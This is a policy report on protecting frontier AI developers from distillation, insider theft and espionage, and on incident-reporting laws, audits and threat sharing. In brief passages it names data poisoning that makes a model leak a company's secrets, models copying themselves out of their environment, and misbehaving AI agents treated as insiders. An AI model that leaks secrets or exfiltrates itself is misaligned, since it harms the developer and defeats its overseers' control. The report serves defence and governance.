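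According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls the use of closed APIs for distillation a long-standing grey area and says that his own institute's Olmo models were trained partly on the outputs of closed models. Mark Zuckerberg has defended the practice as an important principle of open-source AI.

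Critics also point out that the complaining companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. The newsletter post *distilling the arguments down* cites a 2025 404 Media headline, "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". The criticism is a reasonable argument against calling the outputs stolen, but it does not excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names, which would be dishonest whatever the accounts were for.

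Breach of contract is the narrowest description and the easiest to support. Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all treated the campaigns as violations of their terms of service. But a contract claim does little to deter a company on another continent that used false names, which helps explain why developers have turned to the government. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested technology can help solve the problem, at a time when US officials were threatening sanctions.

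Within a developer, the everyday work of linking fake accounts and deciding which to close most resembles fraud prevention, so a fraud team is its natural owner. The security team should handle flaws like the one Xint found, and incident response should handle intrusions through stolen customer keys, as at OpenCode. Lawyers have to approve what the company shares with rivals and any secret changes it makes to a customer's answers. The security committee, with someone from sales present, should decide how many innocent customers the company is willing to inconvenience. Contracts with cloud companies also need to name an owner, since CNAS found that the developer and the cloud provider may each be unsure who should stop a campaign.

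## Insiders, espionage and research secrets

A customer can copy a model's answers but not the methods used to build it. Many of the developer's employees need to read about those methods in code, training notes and chat messages to do their jobs. Most controls on model weights do little to stop these employees from passing the methods on. Encryption doesn't help once the system has decrypted a file for a permitted user. Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour, but researchers normally open research documents. Requiring a second person's approval is practical for checkpoint exports but not for every document that somebody opens. Employees may also know which alerts the security team uses and which rules nobody enforces.

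### Careless, disgruntled, recruited and planted

Careless insiders can leak secrets without meaning any harm. Samsung employees reportedly put confidential material into ChatGPT at least three times, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. Two employees wanted help with code, and a third wanted minutes of a meeting. An approved internal chatbot would probably have prevented more of these leaks than a threat of dismissal, because all three employees were trying to get their work done.

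A disgruntled insider, such as an engineer whose project the company has cancelled, might copy her work before resigning because she thinks of it as hers. Her manager will usually hear about the grievance long before the security team sees any copying.

Recruited insiders act for an outsider who pays, persuades or threatens them. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes a manager who took part in a bribery scheme to pass users' information to Saudi Arabia and its royal family. Prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee of helping Saudi officials, but he had already left the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

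Planted insiders take the job on someone else's behalf. A state can put forward an applicant with real qualifications who does the work well for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose RAND study covers the theft of research methods, concede that such people are hard to detect.

These labels describe motives, which are often harder to prove than the copying itself.

### Linwei Ding at Google

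Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. According to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, the March 2024 indictment accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The magazine Information Age reports that the files included details of Google's chips and of the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

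Prosecutors said a Chinese technology company recruited Ding as its chief technology officer less than a month after the copying began. He then founded his own company and told investors it would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so he would seem to be at work.

ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes how Google discovered the alleged theft. In December 2023 Google noticed Ding uploading more files, and an internal investigator questioned him. He said that he wanted evidence of his work and did not plan to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google then learned of his talk to investors, and the FBI searched his home and his account. The uploads in the indictment began about a year and a half before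 anyone questioned him and ended seven months before the questioning.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. Accounts that describe him simply as convicted of stealing for China, such as The Indian Express's, omit that ruling.

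On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Either way, the penalty is modest for someone who hoped to build a company on what he took, so developers can't rely on the courts for much deterrence.

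### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2025, with a single offence of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports the allegation that cameras had shown Alfozan, the engineer charged, near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On 5 October, footage allegedly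 showed Alfozan inside the room, checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag that held his wallet and identification.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, identifies the tool as Codex and describes repeated questions to it about OpenAI's dealings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. It also reports the claim that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, he had been recording for weeks when a routine check found the device.

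His motive is disputed. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh. His lawyers pointed out that he had an interview for US citizenship in November, and described him as an over-curious tinkerer. That month prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

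A few days later they said that he had trade-secret material on his computer and that one device held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Judge Alex Tse nevertheless ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

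OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the most useful control was someone looking behind a television, since restricting access to the weights would not have stopped anyone from recording a conversation about them.

### An insider-risk programme

A programme against insider threats starts with need-to-know access, which lets people see only what their current work requires. An engineer who changes teams should lose access to the old project the same day. For occasional needs, the company can grant access that expires automatically after a few hours.

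Vetting checks an applicant's identity, previous jobs and conflicts of interest. It would have done little about Ding, who had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files. A company therefore has to repeat the checks when someone moves to a more sensitive job, and require staff to declare outside work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also require staff to report certain relationships, but only at companies defending against leading state groups.

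Monitoring software compares each person's activity with their own past behaviour and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. Other software stops labelled documents from leaving by email or on a USB drive. A company can also give each recipient of a sensitive document a slightly different false detail, so that a leaked copy identifies its recipient. An older method, borrowed from banking, is the compulsory holiday, during which a colleague takes over the job for two weeks and may notice something its usual holder has been hiding.

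When someone leaves, the organization ends their access, recovers equipment and reminds them which information remains confidential. People who plan to take documents usually do so before resigning, so the security team should also review recent downloads. These steps can't remove what the person remembers, and California law generally voids contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

Suing the new employer is difficult too. xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets allegedly taken by an engineer, Xuechen Li. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Whether Li took anything is a separate question. A company that hires from a rival can reduce the risk of such disputes by telling recruits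 in writing to bring no files and by keeping them off projects that closely match their old work for a while.

A reporting channel lets employees raise concerns about a colleague or about themselves. An employee who receives a flattering job offer from a foreign official should be able to report it without losing interesting work, since otherwise they would be better off keeping quiet. Complaints about the company's own conduct, like the warnings that OpenAI staff gave their board, need a separate channel that bypasses the people who monitor employees.

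A joint panel of security, legal and personnel staff decides what to do about a suspicion. Suppose an alert shows that an engineer downloaded 400 documents on a Sunday night. The security team knows which documents they were, the personnel department knows that she has just returned from leave and joined a new project, and the lawyer knows whether the company may search her phone. She looks like a thief if the security team's evidence is considered alone, while her manager might dismiss the alert because he likes her. The panel can ask her what she was doing, unless warning her would let a real thief destroy evidence. It should record its reasons and set a date on which the investigation ends unless someone renews it.

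### How a programme can do harm

The most obvious danger is that investigators treat nationality as evidence. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 300 of them from a country whose government spies heavily on AI developers, and that 1% of those 300 are passing on secrets, ten times the rate among everyone else. That makes three insiders among the 300 and about five among the other 4,700. If the company watched only the 300, it would put 297 innocent people under suspicion and miss most of the insiders.

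This problem has come up in court. During Ding's case, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it had another country been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He did not throw out the charges at that stage, and the theft was real. In another case, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a scientist whom the US government accused of hiding Chinese ties from NASA, after finding no evidence of a plan to defraud the agency, as Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports. In Alfozan's case, the US attorney general publicly described an "attempt by a Saudi national" to steal from OpenAI. Weeks later, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets.

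The company should base access rules on people's jobs and investigations on their behaviour, so that everyone who can read a sensitive file faces the same checks. It should also have someone outside the security team compare how often the panel investigates people of different nationalities, and how often it finds anything.

Monitoring can also discourage whistleblowers. An employee who gathers documents to show that managers ignored a safety test looks much like a thief on a download log. If employees fear that the company will treat them as thieves, they will stop collecting proof or complaining. The panel should therefore have no access to messages in the complaints channel, and an independent reviewer should examine any dismissal of an employee who had recently used it. The reviewer must also be able to uphold the dismissal, because otherwise a thief could protect himself by filing a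 complaint.

The least visible drawback is lost collaboration. Researchers may stop asking another team for help if every request needs a form, and nobody will record the ideas they would otherwise have had.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A research secret that takes a minute to explain is about 150 words, or roughly one kilobyte of text. An egress limit strict enough to make copying out a terabyte of weights take months would let that kilobyte through in a hundredth of a second. An employee could also reveal the secret over dinner, where no second person has to approve the disclosure and no log records it.

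Some algorithmic insights are better protected than others because of their size. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, which few people could memorise. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is valuable but simple enough to explain in casual conversation.

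Their RAND study, published in July 2026, drew on a workshop with 20 experts in San Francisco and on later interviews. It lists 44 attack vectors, six more than RAND's study of weights. Four of the new ones involve watching, listening or asking:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- drawing information out of people in conversation

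The other two are former employees and training data poisoned to make a model gather or leak a company's secrets. Participants consistently ranked human intelligence (bribery, persuasion, planted staff and the like) as the most serious category.

The feasibility scores are based on experts' yes-or-no answers about each method. The researchers converted the totals to a scale from 1 to 5, so a high score shows wide agreement that a method could work, not that it would usually succeed.

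The study sets out five levels of protection for insights, one for each attacker class from OC1 to OC5. A company needs suitable protection for its weights before it adds these measures.

| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; monitoring of important devices | Hardly any |
| 2 | Sharing only within teams that need the work; security training; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
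| 3 | Formal compartments with access lists; labelled documents; no personal devices for research; screening of new staff | Noticeable |
| 4 | Compartments separated by encryption; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere; restrictions on travel and remote work | Changes daily work |
| 5 | Isolated buildings; government-style clearance; nobody in more than one of the top compartments; perhaps living quarters on site | Severe |

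The organising principle is compartmentalisation, which divides secrets so that few people know all of them. Suppose a company has five important methods and 200 researchers, each with an independent 0.5% chance a year of leaking what they know. If everyone knows all five methods, there is a 63% chance that at least one person leaks all five within a year. If a separate group of 40 knows each method, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, but each method has only an 18% chance of leaking, and the chance that all five leak is about 0.02%.

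Real companies would do worse, because managers supervise several groups and researchers talk at lunch. Still, compartments limit the loss from a planted employee even if nobody ever identifies the spy, which few other defenses do.

### Open research or compartments

The best argument for openness is that research depends on people learning things they did not know they needed. Someone working on training data may recognise a fault that has puzzled the hardware team, but only if she can read that team's notes. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and to encourage breakthroughs. Openness also helps safety staff notice a dangerous project while it is still small. Many secrets are short-lived anyway, and if a rival will discover a method independently within six months, a company may lose more by slowing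 its own research to protect the method than by having it stolen.

Supporters of compartments argue that a single talkative employee can permanently give away a company's most valuable insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts widely agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, and rarely disputed the drawbacks. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits outweigh those drawbacks at a particular company. They also disagreed about some physical defences, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which most former intelligence specialists considered essential and some cybersecurity specialists did not.

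Clearance at the fifth level is also difficult because US government clearances generally go only to citizens, and many AI researchers are not US citizens. The study allows an equivalent check instead, but a company would have to design one that did not simply exclude foreigners.

A developer could put a handful of its newest and most powerful methods in compartments, keep ordinary work open to all staff, and release each restricted method to the rest of the staff when rivals catch up. Selected safety reviewers would need access to every compartment. This would make them attractive targets, so the company should keep their number small and log what they read.

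AI agents strengthen the case for compartments, because an employee can now use one to search a large shared codebase without knowing where to look. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access may show people material they could not have opened themselves. The remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it, and to keep secret methods out of its training data, since a model may repeat what it has learned.

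An AI assistant can still produce a sensitive answer by combining twenty documents that are harmless individually. But asking an assistant leaves a record of the question, unlike asking a colleague in the corridor, and prosecutors are relying on such records in the case against Alfozan.

Recent work on standards, including the draft SL5 standard, also treats a misbehaving AI agent as an insider. An agent that writes code for one project should therefore have no more access to other projects than an engineer on that project would.

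## Reporting duties, outside audits and information sharing

A developer that discovers someone has copied a checkpoint has to work through half a dozen rules, because no single law covers stolen model weights. Several of these rules were written for other problems, and the three that are American AI laws start a reporting deadline only after somebody has been hurt.

| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
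|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; the Code applies only to companies that sign it | Serious incidents; under the Code, also theft of weights | Act: without undue delay. Code: five days for a serious security breach | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large companies in listed sectors, such as cloud computing | A "significant" incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | National response team or regulator | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher |
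| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Theft of weights that leads to death or injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Frontier developers with models built or used in the state | The same | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from January 2027 | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
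| US securities rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | A "material" cyber incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Varies by case |

### Europe's AI Act and its code

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under Article 55, these providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

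A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the rules in more detail, but companies may show that they comply in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

A company that signs the Code sets a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who are not states, and anyone else the company expects. To counter insider threats, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the company must run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insiders, check training data for tampering, and isolate models so that they can't easily copy themselves out. According to a sample policy for signatories, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), the protections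 for weights don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes the exfiltration of model weights among such breaches, so a signatory has to report a theft of weights even if nobody has been hurt.

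The Act itself defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, and does not mention stolen weights. A company that hasn't signed the Code (Meta refused in 2025) could argue that it doesn't have to report a theft. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes the criteria for reporting serious incidents as unclear even for signatories.

NIS2, a European directive on the security of important services, has no category for AI developers, but a developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud company. The European Commission's rules for cloud companies treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident in itself, and unpublished weights would usually count as trade secrets. A developer whose weights are stolen may therefore have 24 hours to send a first warning, or no NIS2 deadline at all, depending on how a national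 regulator classifies it.

### Three state laws and the injury condition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts theft of weights or unauthorised access to them as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words.

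The first version of New York's law was broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* shows that that version listed unauthorised access to weights among the events a developer might have to report, but the state replaced the text in March 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

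There is a case for narrowing the reporting duties, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who kept her old permissions for a week after changing teams, and an agency that received hundreds of such reports might miss a serious one. But requiring an injury also excludes a confirmed theft by a foreign state, which the developer can't reverse and which may not hurt anyone for a year. A duty to report confirmed copying of weights, but not every lapse in access, would have avoided both problems. New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to add such a duty.

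A theft can still have legal consequences in these states. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights (Illinois requires this from 2028), and they must follow it. The attorney general can sue if a thief got in because the company ignored its framework, though the risk of a suit is lower if the framework is vague.

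The fines also apply only to these large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no civil penalty under these laws. California Legislature records show that lawmakers cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

### Companies with public shareholders

Under a 2023 SEC rule, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The US attorney general can allow a company to delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

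The rule covers Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It is the only one of these rules under which investors and customers would learn of a theft at the same time as officials. The thief would also learn that the company had noticed, although the company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response.

### One theft, several clocks

Suppose a large American developer confirms at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that someone has copied a checkpoint of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt. The company has EU customers and has signed the Code, and its shares trade in New York.

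| Deadline | Report | What the company may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 10 a.m. | First NIS2 warning, if the developer counts as a cloud company | Who the thief is, and whether he took anything else |
| Thursday 4 February, 10 a.m. | Fuller NIS2 report; a notice to the privacy regulator if the thief also took personal data | Whose data, and how much of it the model can recite |
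| Saturday 6 February | Report to the AI Office under the Code | Whether the thief has the code needed to run the model |
| Tuesday 9 February | SEC filing, if the company decided on Wednesday 3 February that the theft was material | What the theft will cost |
| None | California, New York and Illinois | Whether anyone will use the model to hurt people |

The company should probably send Tuesday's warning even if its lawyers doubt that NIS2 applies. The warning needs to cover little more than whether the company suspects a crime and whether other countries may be affected. Deciding whether to send Thursday's privacy notice is harder, because nobody can list the people whose names are in a file of weights.

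Now suppose that on Monday 22 February police trace a fatal attack on a hospital's computers to the stolen model. In New York and Illinois, the company must report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that the theft led to the death, so by Thursday. The Code allows ten days for reporting a death, until 4 March, and California allows 15 days from discovery, until 9 March. If another attack looks imminent, all three states require the company to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

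The company might argue that the hospital's outdated software caused the death. That dispute could last for months, and "reasonable belief" makes it harder for the company to wait for the answer than California's "discovering" does. Until 22 February, the three state agencies might have known about the theft only from the SEC filing.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees often know about weak security long before an incident occurs. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that a director accused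 in a report does not see it.

If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. That burden could decide a case like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, if the researchers were covered employees who had made a protected report.

A covered employee is defined narrowly as someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A storage engineer who finds a checkpoint on an open server may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of the law. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill. For most people worried about model weights, it is easier to support a complaint that the company violated its own framework than to show a foreseeable risk of more than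 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Illinois has similar protections. New York left them out of its final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* points out. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### What a certificate proves

Most of these duties depend on the company's own account of its security. The usual outside evidence is an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, which is the result of a common American audit of a service company's controls. Either one shows that an auditor examined certain systems and found they met the standard. Customers should check the scope first, because it may cover the systems that serve them but not the research cluster.

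Auditors also work from samples. If ten of a training run's 720 checkpoints are stored in the wrong place, an auditor who examines 25 at random has about a 30% chance of finding at least one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits of the whole company, including its information security, the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more confidential information and covers risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones, and considers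 AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible for now.

For example, an AAL-1 auditor might read the company's list of people with access to the weights. An AAL-2 auditor might pull the access records herself and interview some of the people on the list. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be sure the company wasn't hiding a second copy of the weights in a data centre it hadn't mentioned.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule the same week an attacker exploited it, so a clean audit from the summer would already have been misleading.

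Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, yearly from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no comparable requirement in California or New York. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company that promised little in its framework could pass easily.

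### Objections to outside audits

An auditor who knows how a company protects its weights is another person an attacker could bribe or hack. A thief has already used an access key belonging to METR, an outside tester. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their premises and forbid notes and copies. Auditors can also do most of the audit without accessing the weights, by examining permissions, logs and the results of test break-ins. The full report may be the greater danger, since it could list every weakness the auditor found. Illinois requires the company to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so the company needs to store that copy securely.

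Another objection is that too few people are qualified. Not many are needed at first. If ten developers each required six specialists for two months, that would be 120 months of work, or ten people employed full time for a year. But developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay more. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme, and teams drawn from several firms when no single firm has all the skills.

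Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them. In Illinois, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. Some of them work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including UL Solutions and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from growing demand for audits. Their case for supervising auditors is more convincing because supervision would constrain those employers.

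### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemicals and hospitals

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear sites, chemicals and health care. Besides capable leadership, the regimes needed clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

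The state AI laws set weak requirements because they let each developer write its own. Only Illinois has regular outside checks. Regulators in other industries go further. At American nuclear plants, for example, they stage mock attacks to test the guards. Regulators can also lose their authority, as happened in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew the legal basis for the main federal security programme for chemical plants.

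Mitch and colleagues compare four models for AI:

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement. In their view, the choice depends mainly on how dangerous one expects AI to become. Only mandatory standards would cover every high-risk developer and aim to stop foreign states. A developer with little government business could ignore the second model, though few large American developers are likely to give up federal contracts.

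The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is closest to the fourth model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that dropped its auditor would face criticism and might anger the president. But the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive claims about security, so a public promise under the accord may carry some legal risk.

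### How developers share threat information

A thief who fails at one developer may try another, so a warning can help a rival even if it comes too late for the first victim. The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that all six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). Neither xAI nor the Chinese developers belong to the forum.

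Suppose one member finds that an intruder used a particular server address to collect stolen files. It sends the address to the other members with a label stating who else may see it. They search their own logs for the address, and a match shows that the same group has accessed their systems. Members can share information this way without revealing how far the intruder got.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and power companies already have similar centres. When Meserole described the existing channels to Congress 11 months later, he did not mention an AI centre, and he advised policymakers to strengthen those channels instead of creating entirely new ones. He runs one of them, so he has an interest in this advice, but he is right that trusted relationships take time to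 build. A new centre could still help by including developers outside the forum, as well as the cloud companies, data suppliers and testers that thieves may approach first.

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information, because rivals who discuss prices or agree to delay a product may break it. Sharing an attacker's network address is much safer. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause concern. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities is closer to a product plan, so sharing it may carry more legal risk. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on this, on export controls (which might restrict what a company can tell a foreign partner), and on when information given to the government could become public.

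The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress has revived it for only months at a time, so a company's lawyers have to check that it is still in force before relying on it. The Act is also poorly suited to warnings about what a model can do, which may not count as signs of an attack.

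Governments can offer several things in return. The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Under NIS2, the national response team should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and advise the company if asked. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its penetration testers and staff vetting. After a theft, intelligence may be the most valuable of these, because an agency that watches foreign hackers may be able to tell the company whether a state has the stolen checkpoint.
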